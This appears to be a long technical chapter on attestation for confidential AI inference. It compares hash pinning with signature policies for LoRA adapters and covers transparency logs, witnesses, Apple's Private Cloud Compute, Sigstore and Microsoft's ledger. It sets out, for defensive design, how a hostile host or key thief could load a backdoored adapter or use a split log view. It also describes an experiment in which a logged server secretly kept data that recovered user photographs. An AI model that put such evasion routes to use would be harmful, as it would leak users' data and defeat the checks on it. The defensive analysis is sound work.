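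An issuer can approve a container's permissions as well as its files. For example, the tool's debug option produces a fragment that allows a shell inside the container and turns on logging. A customer who imports a feed therefore has to trust the issuer with both. Many customers already accept a few fragments without choosing them, because the tool includes Azure's own by default for tasks such as mounting storage and secrets, though an option excludes them.

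The three limits would suit adapters well. In the running example, each customer's adapter could have its own feed, and its weekly version number could serve as the SVN. But since Parma doesn't detect a hot swap inside a container, the operator would need to build the same limits into the loader.

### Intel SGX: one program or everything from one signer

Intel SGX, which predates confidential VMs, protects a part of a program, called an enclave, and gives each enclave two identities, held in registers. According to *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (2013), MRENCLAVE identifies the enclave's code and data, and MRSIGNER identifies an authority over the enclave. That authority is the developer who signed it.

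A diagram from MIT CSAIL shows how the processor checks an enclave's signature and hash at launch. The developer signs a structure that contains the enclave's expected hash, a product number, a security version number (SVN) and the permitted attributes. The processor checks the signature and confirms that the signed hash matches the one it measured. It also stores a hash of the signer's public key as MRSIGNER. The attestation evidence contains both the enclave hash and MRSIGNER, so a relying party can accept one exact enclave or any enclave from a given signer.

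The same choice arises when an enclave encrypts data to keep on disk, which Intel calls sealing. The processor derives the encryption key from one of the two identities, and Intel describes the selection as "an important developer decision". With MRENCLAVE, a new version of the program gets a different key and cannot simply read its predecessor's data. With MRSIGNER, according to Intel's processor manual, the key also depends on the product number and SVN. An enclave with signer S′, product number P′ and SVN v′ can obtain the key for (S, P, v) only if

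S′ = S and P′ = P and v′ ≥ v

An enclave at SVN 3 can read data sealed at SVN 1 or 2, but an old enclave at SVN 2 cannot read data sealed by the fixed version at SVN 3. This limit does not restrict newer enclaves, so if the signer releases a malicious one at SVN 4, it can read everything the earlier versions sealed.

Cloud key-release rules offer the same choice. One example in Microsoft's documentation requires a particular signer, a particular enclave hash and an SVN above 1, so every update needs a new hash in the rule even when the signer stays the same. Deleting the hash condition would turn the example into a signature policy, but the rule would then admit every product from that signer with a high enough SVN. Whoever writes the rule would also need to add the product number.

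The SGX report doesn't cover the relying party's approval rule, which the relying party can change at any time. The report contains the exact hash even when the rule checks only the signer.

| Design | What the evidence covers | Who can change the rule without changing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Containers | The policy's address, but not its text | Administrators of the key broker |
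| Confidential Space | Neither; it contains the image's hash and signatures | Administrators of the data owner's cloud project |
| Azure fragments | The text: issuer, feed and minimum SVN | Nobody, although the issuer can approve more containers |
| Intel SGX | Neither; it contains the enclave's hash, signer, product number and SVN | The relying party |

For a service with outside clients, Azure's arrangement is the best model. The 50 organisations in the running example don't administer the operator's key broker or its cloud project, so they can only hold the operator to a rule whose text is in the measured configuration. If the operator prefers to keep the policy in a broker, it can put the policy's hash in the measured configuration next to the broker's address. The loader can then reject a changed policy, but every legitimate change will require a new measurement.

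### When the file changes after the check

A signature shows that the bytes were correct when the loader checked them. If the loader verifies an adapter on the host's disk and then gives vLLM the path to the same file, vLLM reads the disk again, and a hostile host can replace the file between the two reads. For a 35 MB adapter, the remedy from step 7 is enough. The loader verifies a copy in protected memory, and vLLM reads that copy.

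Full weights may be too large for the loader to read entirely before accepting them, so the signer can instead sign a statement containing the root hash, data size and salt of a dm-verity disk. The loader checks the signature once, over a few hundred bytes, and gives these values to the kernel, which checks each block as it would for a pinned root hash. An operator could then release a new 183 GB fine-tuned variant without changing the measurement.

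The artifact a name refers to can also change after a check. For example, an image's owner can move a container tag such as `latest` to a different image. Kyverno, which enforces policies on Kubernetes clusters, therefore replaces the tag with the image's hash once the signature has passed. A similar Kubernetes policy, *verify image signatures*, does the same unless the operator turns the option off. Both belong to the cluster's management software, which a TEE doesn't trust, so an attested loader has to replace names with hashes itself.

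The signer faces the same problem before signing. In Google's tutorial, Primus can sign an image by its tag or by its hash, and Secundus owns the registry that holds the image. If Primus signs by tag, Secundus could move the tag between the audit and the signing, and Primus would approve a program it had not audited. Signing the hash of the audited image prevents this. Likewise, the job that tests an adapter should pass the signer the hash of the tested files instead of a path to read them from later.

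### A valid signature on the wrong adapter

A signed statement needs to include the adapter's name for the same reason that a pinned list does. If the operator of the example service signed all 200 adapters with one key, and each signature covered only the adapter's hash, a hostile host could give the loader a hospital's adapter in place of a law firm's. The law firm's users would then get answers from a model trained for the hospital, and might be able to extract any training text it had memorised.

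Container signatures have a similar weakness. According to *containers-policy.json*, the documentation of the policy format, signatures made with cosign, a widely used tool, contain only the name of the repository. These signatures cannot stop someone from substituting another signed image from the same repository, such as an older release.

Separate signing keys for each customer would stop the host from swapping the hospital's adapter with the law firm's, if the policy ties each key to one customer. But the host could still swap two adapters belonging to the same customer, or supply an old version of the right one, so the signed statement itself has to identify the adapter and its version.

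It also has to identify the base model. The matrices B and A fit any W with the same dimensions, so a server could load an adapter without an error onto a different fine-tuned variant of the model it was trained on. The result, W₂ + (α/r)BA, would be a model that nobody had tested, even though both parts had valid signatures. A root hash like the one Modelwrap computes identifies the exact weights. A name isn't enough, because an operator can change the weights and keep the name.

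The constant α also needs protection, and adapters commonly store it in a configuration file next to the weights. If the signature covered only the weights, the host could set α to zero and switch the adapter off, or raise it far above the value the customer tested. The signature therefore has to cover every file the server reads.

### The fields of a signed statement

For one adapter in the running example, a complete statement could look like this:

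```
type:      adapter-approval/1
customer:  customer-117
adapter:   contracts
version:   42
base:      sha256:<root hash of the base model>
files:     adapter_config.json        sha256:<hash>
           adapter_model.safetensors  sha256:<hash>
```

The type prevents a signature made for one purpose from being used for another. Without it, an attacker might find a different document signed with the same key, such as a test report, that the loader could read as an approval.

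Let s be the statement and σ its signature. The loader accepts the adapter only if all of these hold:

- σ is a valid signature on s from a key in the policy, and the policy lets that key approve adapters for s.customer;
- s.type is `adapter-approval/1`;
- s.customer and s.adapter match the name that clients will use to select the adapter;
- s.version is at least the minimum for that adapter;
- s.base equals the root hash of the base model that is running;
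- every file in protected memory has the hash listed in s.files, and there are no other files.

The third condition needs care with vLLM because a load request gives the adapter's name and path separately, so a host could request the hospital's files under the law firm's name. The loader can prevent this by ignoring the name in the request and registering the adapter under the name in the signed statement. The last condition excludes unlisted files because the server might read an extra file in the adapter's directory.

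### How much the OpenSSF format provides

An operator doesn't have to invent the whole format, because the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing machine-learning models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF (2025) introduced it with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Microsoft and other companies. According to OpenSSF, the software can sign model files of any type and size. It can sign with ordinary key pairs, with certificates, or without long-lived keys, and the signature format is the same in each case.

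Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the three layers of an OMS signature. The innermost is a statement in the in-toto format, a standard way to record claims about files. An envelope around it holds the statement and the signature together. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds the material that a verifier needs to check the signature. The signer stores all three layers in a single file next to the model.

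In *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of the project's Python package, the inner statement contains a list of file paths with their hashes, a type, and a dictionary for further data. The developers plan to use the dictionary for information such as the model card, a document that describes the model. Compared with the adapter statement above, the format leaves several gaps:

| Field | Provided by OMS |
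|---|---|
| Type | Yes, the same for every model |
| File paths and hashes | Yes |
| Customer and adapter name | No |
| Version | No |
| Base model's hash | No |

OMS therefore protects the adapter's contents, including α if the configuration file is in the signed directory, but it doesn't prevent the exchange between the hospital and the law firm.

Some contributors propose filling part of the gap with separate signed statements. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes the model signature from a provenance statement, which describes how someone built the model, and a bill of materials, which lists its components, including any foundation model underneath. In a companion proposal, ralphbean suggests that each of these documents refer to the model by its root hash, to show that they all concern the same files. A loader could then find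 the base model in the bill of materials, but it would have to verify several signatures, confirm that the root hashes match, and know which key may sign each document. These are still proposals, and OpenSSF's *Signing ML Artifacts* lists support for signed provenance as a goal for later releases.

Until then, an operator can put the missing fields in a file, such as `approval.json`, and add it to the adapter's directory before signing. The OMS signature then covers that file along with the weights. The standard verification tool confirms only that none of the files has changed, so the loader has to compare the customer, name, version and base model with its own policy. Clients need to read the loader's code to know whether it does this. Customers can still use the standard tool to check an adapter before they hand it over.

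## Requiring an entry in a public log

Under a signature policy, the key holder can approve a file in private. If someone steals the key and signs a harmful adapter in one customer's name, the loaders accept it, and neither the customer nor the 50 organisations has a record of the approval. The operator can reduce this risk by having the loader also require proof that the approval appears in a transparency log. Anyone can then read the approvals, and nobody can get a file loaded, even on one machine, without leaving a public entry.

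The loader can't read a million-entry log for every adapter, and it can't rely on a hostile host's claim to have found the entry. So it needs a short proof that it can check on its own.

### A proof for one entry

The log arranges its entries as the leaves of a hash tree. dm-verity does the same with disk blocks, but here each node has two children instead of 128. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses these formulas, and many later logs follow it:

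```
leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)
node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)
```

The different first bytes prevent an attacker from passing off an internal node as an entry. After adding new entries, the log operator signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries and the root hash.

Suppose the log has eight entries, e0 to e7, and the loader wants to check e5. Let h[a..b] be the hash that covers entries a to b. The host supplies three hashes, h[4], h[6..7] and h[0..3], and the loader computes the rest:

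```
h[5]    = H(0x00 ‖ e5)
h[4..5] = H(0x01 ‖ h[4]    ‖ h[5])
h[4..7] = H(0x01 ‖ h[4..5] ‖ h[6..7])
h[0..7] = H(0x01 ‖ h[0..3] ‖ h[4..7])
```

If h[0..7] equals the root hash in the signed tree head, e5 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. To fake one for a missing entry, an attacker would need to find two inputs with the same hash.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a proof in a log of n entries has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes. A million lies between 2¹⁹ = 524,288 and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so a proof in a log of a million entries takes up to 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. In a full tree of 2²⁰ entries, the 20 hashes cover 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288 entries, which together make up every entry except the one being checked. With exactly a million entries the tree is not full, and the last 16,960 entries have shorter proofs of 12 to 19 hashes.

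The proofs add a negligible amount of data for the example service. If the operator uses a shared log of a million entries, the proofs for a week's 200 adapters total 128 KB per machine, compared with 7 GB for the adapters. A log that held only this service's approvals would have 10,400 entries after a year and need 14 hashes per proof.

### Proving that nothing has disappeared

The root hash changes whenever the log grows. A client that saw a tree head yesterday therefore needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything from yesterday.

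Say the client remembers a head for six entries and now receives one for eight. The log supplies h[0..3], h[4..5] and h[6..7], and the client computes two roots:

```
old root = H(0x01 ‖ h[0..3] ‖ h[4..5])
new root = H(0x01 ‖ h[0..3] ‖ H(0x01 ‖ h[4..5] ‖ h[6..7]))
```

If the old root matches the remembered head and the new root matches today's, the first six entries are the same in both versions of the log. If the operator had altered e2 in the meantime, h[0..3] would have changed, and no single value could satisfy both equations. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. The client needs to store only the most recent head.

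### Two versions of one log

A consistency proof compares a client's view of the log only with that client's earlier view, so it doesn't protect against a split view, in which the operator keeps two trees and shows them to different clients. For example, entry 900,001 could approve a backdoored adapter for the law firm in the tree shown to the loader, while the same position holds a harmless entry in the tree shown to the law firm. Every inclusion proof and consistency proof would pass for both.

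If the loader and the law firm compared tree heads, they would have two signed statements with the same number of entries but different root hashes, which would prove that the operator cheated. But the host controls the loader's network connection and can prevent the comparison.

Independent witnesses solve this. A witness is an organisation that remembers the latest head it signed, and adds its signature to a new head only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The loader then refuses any head with fewer than k signatures from a list of n witnesses. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting heads. If f of the witnesses are dishonest and sign both, the two heads can collect at most

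(n − f) + 2f = n + f

signatures between them. Each head needs k, so a split view is impossible when 2k > n + f. With five witnesses, one of them dishonest, the loader has to require four signatures. Three would be too few, because the dishonest witness could sign both heads and two honest witnesses could sign each. The price of requiring four is that new adapters stop loading whenever two witnesses are offline.

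The measured configuration should include the witnesses' public keys and the threshold k, since otherwise the host could choose witnesses it controls. Witnesses check only that the log grows without changing earlier entries, so they would sign a log that contained the backdoored adapter.

### What the loader checks, and who notices

A loader that enforces this rule runs all the checks on the signed statement from the previous section and adds three more:

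- the log's key, as listed in the measured configuration, signed the tree head;
- at least k of the listed witnesses signed the same head;
- the inclusion proof leads from the signed statement to the root hash in that head.

These checks guarantee that the approval is public by the time the adapter loads, but not that anybody has read it. Suppose a thief signs a harmful adapter for customer 117 at 02:00, logs it, and has it running on all 40 machines by 02:05. If the customer's monitoring software reads the log every hour, it raises an alarm by about 03:00. If the staff need two more hours to react, the adapter will have been answering users for almost three hours, and users can't take back the prompts they sent in that time. If nobody reads the log, the rule only provides a record for later investigators.

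Detection also depends on who reads the log. Customer 117 knows which versions it produced, so it can spot any other entry in its name. The 50 organisations can see the same entries but have no list to compare them with.

An operator could make the log partly preventive by having the loader reject entries less than 24 hours old, which would give each customer a day to object. The loader needn't trust the host's clock if the witnesses sign the time along with each head. It can ask for one head that contains the entry and a second, dated at least 24 hours later, that extends the first. The delay would also apply to urgent corrections, and an objection helps only if the operator can withdraw the approval.

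### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies a log rule to the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system (PCC) in 2024, the company records the measurements of all code that runs on its nodes in an append-only log. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The device asks for nodes, and a load balancer outside the protected system returns a small set that are likely to be free.
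2. The device checks each node's certificate and attested measurements, and looks for a release in the log that matches them.
3. It encrypts the key to its request only for the nodes that pass.

A node that runs software missing from the public log never gets the key to decrypt a request. The load balancer doesn't learn who sent the request, because the request metadata leaves out personal identifiers and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. This makes it hard for an attacker to steer one person's requests to a chosen machine.

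The device accepts any release that Apple has approved and logged, so this is a signature policy with a log requirement rather than hash pinning. Apple can put a new release into service without any user's consent, and researchers may be able to inspect it only afterwards. Apple promises to publish the binaries within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates become available if that is sooner. This delay may be tolerable for an operating system that changes every few weeks, but with an adapter updated weekly, a 90-day wait would mean that twelve newer versions had come out before researchers could inspect a given version.

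Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs on a Mac and lets outsiders list the releases, verify the log's consistency, download the binaries and boot a release in a virtual machine. Apple also pays up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on a node.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the device-side software and found that it follows Apple's protocol in outline. Nobody outside Apple can rebuild the binaries from source and check that they match, so the source code Apple publishes is only a guide to what runs. In one test, the researchers overwrote the signature on the token that shows a device may use PCC. The published server code checks that signature, yet the nodes still answered, so they concluded that the check exists but seems to be switched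 off. The practical damage is small because an attacker would still need other valid tokens. The result matters for anyone who relies on a log, because a reviewer who read only the source would have reached the wrong conclusion about the running system.

### Models and adapters on a PCC node

PCC serves adapters, and Dittmar and colleagues found that each request from a device includes the names of a model and an adapter, along with other settings. How and when those files get onto a node is less clear than the rule for code.

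Apple does not allow hot swapping of code. All code that can run on a node must be in a trust cache, a list of permitted code that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can change or extend it while the node runs. Apple also rules out any mechanism that would widen administrators' access at runtime by loading more software.

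Apple promises less for weights. It says that model assets have the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, the sealed disk that holds the operating system on a Mac. That protection stops an attacker from altering a file, but it does not by itself determine which files a node may load or exclude files that arrive after the node has started serving users.

Apple distributes parts of the system in packages called cryptexes. They first appeared on security research iPhones, where a cryptex consists of a disk image and a trust cache for its contents, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026). Macs also load extra cryptexes for their AI features. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) lists "codeless cryptexes", model weights and configuration as things a PCC reviewer has to examine besides ordinary code. A codeless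 cryptex would be a natural way to deliver an adapter, and a lock that covers only code might not stop one from being added after the lock is applied.

ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a reorganisation of Apple's security guide on 7 July 2026. Its copy of the guide's contents list includes a topic on runtime settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a node's behaviour during a boot session. The heading suggests that some data can reach a running node, but it doesn't identify the data, which may not include adapters.

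PCC is therefore a good precedent for refusing new code after launch but a weak one for any particular rule about adapters. An operator copying its design should settle three questions that Apple's posts leave open: whether a new adapter changes the attested measurement, whether it gets its own log entry, and whether a node can accept it between requests.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to machines in Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same requirements. Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple still promises to publish all the binaries. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack, the software underneath the confidential VMs, so that outsiders can inspect it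 too. Parma and Tinfoil treat the host as an attacker and leave it out of the measurement. Apple measures the host too because it does not want to rely on the VM's isolation alone, for example against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

Apple added two further defences. One is a second log, an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which Apple presents as protection against supply-chain attacks. This log makes it possible to distinguish a server in a Google data centre from a genuine chip that an attacker has bought and opened in a laboratory. A software log alone can't do this, since both can report the right measurement.

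The other defence is to base software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. A root of trust is the hardware whose keys make the rest of the evidence believable, such as Intel's processor or Google's Titan security chip. An attacker who extracted the keys from one vendor's chip would still have to defeat another's. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

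Husain and Nguyen agree that using several vendors makes a physical compromise harder, but point out that users then also have to trust more firmware, attestation systems and supply chains. They add that extra roots of trust do not limit what an approved program does with the data it legitimately receives.

### Sigstore and its ten-minute certificates

In Apple's design, the log supplements a signing key that Apple guards. Sigstore, the open-source project whose bundle format OpenSSF's model signatures use, makes the log do part of the key's work. A signer can use it without keeping a long-term private key:

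1. The signer's software generates a temporary key pair and logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the temporary public key to that identity. It expires after ten minutes.
3. The software signs the file, records the signature in Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and discards the private key.

A loader that checks the adapter a month later finds an expired certificate. It can still accept the signature if it knows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. For a certificate valid from time a to time b, and a signature recorded at time t, the condition is

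a ≤ t ≤ b

The time t can't come from the signer, because someone who recovered an old temporary key could then sign a new file today and backdate it. In Sigstore's original design, t comes from the log, which signs the time at which it added the entry. Newer versions can use a separate timestamping service instead. If the loader doesn't check that t falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, a recovered key can be used indefinitely.

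The measured configuration of the example service would then contain an identity instead of a public key, such as one release workflow in the operator's code repository. It would also need the keys of Sigstore's certificate authority, its log and any timestamping service. Between releases there is no signing key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account or the workflow can obtain valid certificates. The rightful owner can search the log for signatures it didn't make, which is the main reason to require the log entry even when t comes from elsewhere.

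AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, an article based on a talk by the security entrepreneur Jonathan Mortensen, names Sigsum as another log besides Rekor that developers outside Apple can use. Mortensen advises clients to check that a binary is in the log and that a reviewer they trust has accepted it. With 200 new adapters a week, few clients could keep up with the second check.

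### Microsoft's Signing Transparency service

Microsoft's Signing Transparency service runs its log inside TEEs. *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), which the security firm IOActive wrote for Microsoft, describes a ledger that runs on three nodes in Azure and is intended to use AMD's confidential VMs. A publisher submits a signed claim about a piece of software. The service checks the claim against a registration policy, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt proving that the ledger includes it.

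Unlike a plain log, this log can reject entries under its registration policy. For example, it could reject an adapter approval from an unknown signer, but it could not detect a harmful adapter signed with the right key.

Running the ledger in TEEs also gives clients a different defence against a split view, because a client that checks the ledger's attestation has evidence that the nodes run code written to keep a single history. But if the ledger and the attested AI service both run on AMD hardware, one flaw in that hardware could undermine both the log and the loader. Witnesses on unrelated systems would not share that flaw.

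IOActive reviewed the source code and tested a deployed copy between 28 April and 13 June 2025. Only one of its four findings had a security impact, which it rated medium. The function that reads AMD attestation reports filled in two fields, the digest of the author's key and the report's identifier, from a variable that it had already emptied. A policy script that compared those fields might have been checking meaningless data. Microsoft fixed the mistake, and IOActive verified the fix. The other three findings were informational: an unverified download of a development tool, a known scripting-engine flaw that the service's build could not reach, and interfaces that disclosed internal configuration.

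IOActive called the security of the service robust. Its assessment is good evidence about the code but weaker evidence about the log that customers use, because it excluded the underlying hardware, the initial setup of a deployment and the production service. IOActive warned that someone who set up the service with compromised software could later make malicious changes that the ledger would record as normal, and recommended making the setup repeatable so that others can verify it. It also praised Microsoft's formal specifications of how the nodes agree on the ledger's contents, but did not check them independently.

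| System | Who can add an entry | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Apple | Binaries within 90 days, part of the source code, demonstration models |
| Sigstore | Anyone with an account at an accepted identity provider | The entry, and the file if its publisher releases it |
| Microsoft Signing Transparency | Registered users whose claims satisfy the policy | The ledger's entries and the service's source code |

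### An entry for secret weights

Logs of software are useful because reviewers can obtain the program behind an entry. Even PCC does not offer this for weights. Apple's research environment runs inference only against demonstration models, and Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders do not have open access to the production models. The researchers repeated selected requests to a production model over about three months, got the same answers, and concluded that the model had not changed.

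Husain and Nguyen ran an experiment on how little a log check can reveal about a program's behaviour. They studied Apple Reference Image, a 2026 feature that sends raw photographs to PCC to establish that a real camera took them. Instead of using Apple's servers, they built two small ones that each resized a photograph and returned it. One also ran a training step on a copy of 64 × 64 pixels and stored part of the gradient, the set of adjustments that training would make to a model. They put the measurements of both programs in a simulated log. The client accepted both servers for all 27 test photographs, and the returned files were identical byte for byte. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, so the check itself worked.

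The stored data was as good as a copy of the input. For a neuron in the first layer, with weights W and bias b, the gradients satisfy

∇W = ∇b · x

where x is the input and ∇b is a single number. Dividing one by the other recovers x. The 64 × 64 pixels, with three colours and four bytes for each value, take up 48 KB, and the reconstruction differed from the original by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per value.

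The outcome was partly predetermined because the researchers logged the dishonest program themselves. Publication lets reviewers read such a program, and a reviewer who read this one would have found the lines that store the gradient. Reviewers are much less likely to find harmful behaviour in published weights, because no suspicious line reveals it. Husain and Nguyen make the same point about neural networks in general. An adapter can't write to a disk unless the server's code allows it, so a locked server limits the damage. The adapter can still give bad advice on certain topics or, if the model can search the web, put parts of a confidential prompt into a search query.

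For one of the 200 private adapters in the example, a log entry shows outsiders that a version exists, when the operator approved it and what its hash is. Outsiders can count the versions and notice an unusual one, such as an update at 02:00 from a customer that always publishes on Fridays. If an auditor has tested the weights, as in Imamura's proposal for attested audits, outsiders can match the hash in the audit report to the hash in the log. They can't examine the adapter itself, but the customer that trained it can, since it has the file and can recompute the hash.

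Even a public log entry can contain sensitive information. If it included the customer's real name, competitors could see who uses the service and how often they retrain. The hash of a 35 MB weight file reveals nothing to someone who lacks the file. The hash of `adapter_config.json` might reveal the settings in it, because there are only a few and a reader could hash the likely combinations until one matched. The operator can prevent this by logging a single hash of the statement combined with a long random value, and giving the statement and the value to the loader and the customer.

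But if the operator hid the whole statement this way, customers could no longer spot unfamiliar entries in their own names, which is the log's main use. As a compromise, the operator can leave a pseudonym such as `customer-117` readable and hide the rest. Each customer can then count its own entries and ask the operator to explain any it did not expect, though outsiders can also see how often each unnamed customer updates.

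## What a client can conclude from an attested policy

If one of the 50 organisations connects to the example service, finds the measurement it expects, and has read the loader's code and configuration, it can predict something about every file the machine will load until it restarts. Johnson and colleagues made the same kind of argument for Parma. How much the organisation can predict depends on whether the rule approves adapters by signature or by exact hash.

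Let A(t) be the set of artifacts in the machine's memory at time t. Under hash pinning with a list L, the client can conclude that

A(t) ⊆ L

at every moment until the restart. Under a signature policy, let S(t) be the set of files that the key holder has signed by time t and that fall within the policy's limits. The client can conclude only that

A(t) ⊆ S(t)

The client can read the whole hash list L when it checks. The set of signed files S(t) grows each time the key holder signs another file, so nobody can list its future members. Without a public log, the client can't list its present members either.

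If the operator keeps last week's versions on a pinned list alongside the current ones, the client knows only that the adapter under a given name is one of two files, and the host can choose between them.

Both formulas limit what a machine may load, but neither shows that an adapter is used to produce an answer. A machine that had loaded nothing would satisfy both. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that runs one private adapter on a public base model inside Intel's confidential VMs. They check separately that the approved program is running, that it uses the approved bytes, and that the adapter affects the output. In 400 test dialogues, the service produced exactly the same tokens as ordinary inference in the same VM, so protection didn't alter the answers. Because the adapter is fixed, approving the program determines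 which adapter is used. With 200 adapters, a client also needs to establish from the server's code that a request for one adapter can't be served by another or fall back to the base model.

### Five questions under four rules

The table below assumes that the rule is in the measured configuration, that a pinned list has one hash for each adapter name, and that the client compares the measurement with one it recorded itself. For hash pinning, "with a log" means that the operator logs every new list and clients accept only logged lists. For a signature policy, it means that the loader requires a log entry for every approval.

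| Question | Hash pinning | Hash pinning with a log | Signature policy | Signature policy with a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights are loaded now? | The listed file | The listed file | Some file signed under that name | One of the files logged under that name |
| Have they changed since yesterday? | No, if the measurement is the same | No, if the measurement is the same | Unknown | No, if the policy accepts only one logged version; otherwise unknown |
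| Who approved them? | Not shown | Someone able to publish the list | Someone with the signing key | Someone with the signing key, at a known time |
| Do other clients get the same ones? | Yes, if they see the same measurement | Yes, if they see the same measurement; the log shows any other lists | Unknown | Yes, if the policy accepts only one logged version; otherwise unknown |
| Will the client notice a later change? | Yes, before it sends data | Yes, and anyone can read the new list | No | It can see new approvals, but not a switch between logged versions |

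The last column has so many conditions because a log entry proves that someone approved a file, not that a machine loaded it. After a month, customer 117's adapter has four logged versions. If the policy accepts all four, the host can switch between them every hour without adding an entry. Raising the minimum version every week would rule out the older ones, but it would also change the measurement each time.

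Signatures show who approved a file better than hashes do, because a measurement doesn't identify who chose the files on a list of hashes. If each customer signs its own adapters, a client learns that the file running under customer 117's name was signed by someone with customer 117's key, even though the client can't examine the weights.

Some systems let an authorised person replace the rule while the service runs, and then the client has to trust that person too. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest and deployment updates* describes the options in MarbleRun, the company's software for coordinating groups of attested programs, where a file called the manifest sets the rules. If nobody can change the manifest, clients can audit it once and need not trust any other party. If it permits package updates, clients have to trust the vendors of those packages. If one user may replace the whole manifest,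 clients have to trust that user. The operator can instead require several people to acknowledge each new version.

According to Edgeless Systems' *Immutable deployments with Contrast*, a client can establish that nobody can change a deployment's manifest only by checking that neither the current manifest nor any earlier one contained an owner's key for updates or recovery. The check has to include recovery keys because they can also be used to force through a change.

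A service's rule may not cover the weights at all. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar) audits the encrypted option of the AI service Venice, which sends requests through an attested gateway to an attested router and then to a GPU machine. Bednar verified the attestation as far as the router, but found that the measured claims did not cover the serving software or the model weights. The gateway also built its code at start-up instead of running a fixed program, so even the measured part identified the software only loosely. A client's checks on this service could all pass without answering any of the five questions.

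*Verifying Your Deployment*, from the AI company Cohere, explains that client-side software refuses to connect unless the attestation evidence satisfies an approved policy. On AMD machines, the client can compare the policy's hash with a published release that Cohere has signed and logged. Cohere lists what this check confirms: the firmware, the operating system, the inference workload and the GPU. The list doesn't include the weights, so a client who sees "policy matched" needs to read the measured configuration to find out whether anything pins them.

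### Testing Google's claim

According to Google's tutorial on signed images, approving images by signature causes "no security regression" compared with listing their hashes, because "the trust boundaries remain the same". In the tutorial's example, Primus both signs Secundus's programs and writes the condition for releasing data to them.

The claim depends on three premises, which hold to different degrees even in this example. One is that the same party approves programs under both methods, and here Primus does. Google's verifier has to check the signatures, but Primus already relied on that verifier to report the hash, so using signatures doesn't involve a new party.

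Another premise is that anyone who can use the signing key could already have edited the condition. In Google's tutorial, Primus creates the key in the cloud project that also holds the condition, so an attacker who took over the project could use the key or edit the condition. But the tutorial also allows a key pair that cosign generates on an ordinary computer. Someone who stole that key from an auditor's laptop could approve a program without access to the project, which was impossible when the condition listed hashes.

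The claim also requires approvals to end in the same way, and they do not. When Primus replaces one hash with another in its condition, the old program loses access to the data. The signature condition in the tutorial contains a key fingerprint but no version or date, so every program Primus has signed with that key still satisfies it. If Primus signs release 5, finds a flaw and signs release 6, Secundus can keep running release 5. The regression is modest because Primus did audit release 5, and Primus can fix it by changing the key or adding a condition on the hash.

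The claim fails more seriously when the operator holds the key, as in the running example. Under hash pinning, the operator can put a harmful adapter on the list, but all 50 organisations see a new measurement before they send any data, and each can refuse it. Under a signature policy, the operator alone approves the adapter, and the organisations get neither notice nor a chance to refuse. Google writes that signatures let a data owner "delegate some amount of trust to the image signer". This delegation leaves the trust boundary unchanged only if the data owner is also the signer.

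AWS offers the same choice for its Nitro Enclaves. A key-release rule can check PCR0, a hash of the exact enclave image, or PCR8, a hash of the certificate that signed the image. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* recommends PCR8, together with a register that identifies the machine's assigned role, for the most flexibility, because the rule still works after the image changes. A company that signs its own images to unlock its own keys is in Primus's position, and loses little by checking the signer instead of the exact image.

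A third party can also hold the signing key. Apache Teaclave, a platform for joint computation in Intel enclaves, is designed on the assumption that users don't trust whoever built the software. Its *Mutual Attestation* therefore treats the builder's identity as insufficient and requires the exact hash of each enclave. The enclaves also need to verify one another, but two programs can't each contain the other's hash, because inserting one hash would change the other. Instead, outside auditors review the software and sign the hashes they approve, and each enclave contains the auditors' public keys.

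This arrangement also changes the trust boundary, since users accept future approvals they haven't seen. It is still much better for them than trusting the builder, provided they chose the auditors. The example service could require a second signature from an auditor the 50 organisations had named, so that a harmful adapter would need approval from both the auditor and the operator.

### When a hash adds little

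There is a good case against asking clients to check hashes at all. A client can use hashes of private weights only to check whether two sets of weights are the same. Imamura traces this limit to a 2004 argument by Sadeghi and Stüble about program hashes. Most clients couldn't interpret a weight file even if they had it.

Finding the right hash independently also takes effort. Edgeless Systems tells clients who want to verify someone else's Contrast deployment to work on their own trustworthy computer, obtain the deployment files, repeat any changes the operator made to the generated manifest, and review every container definition.

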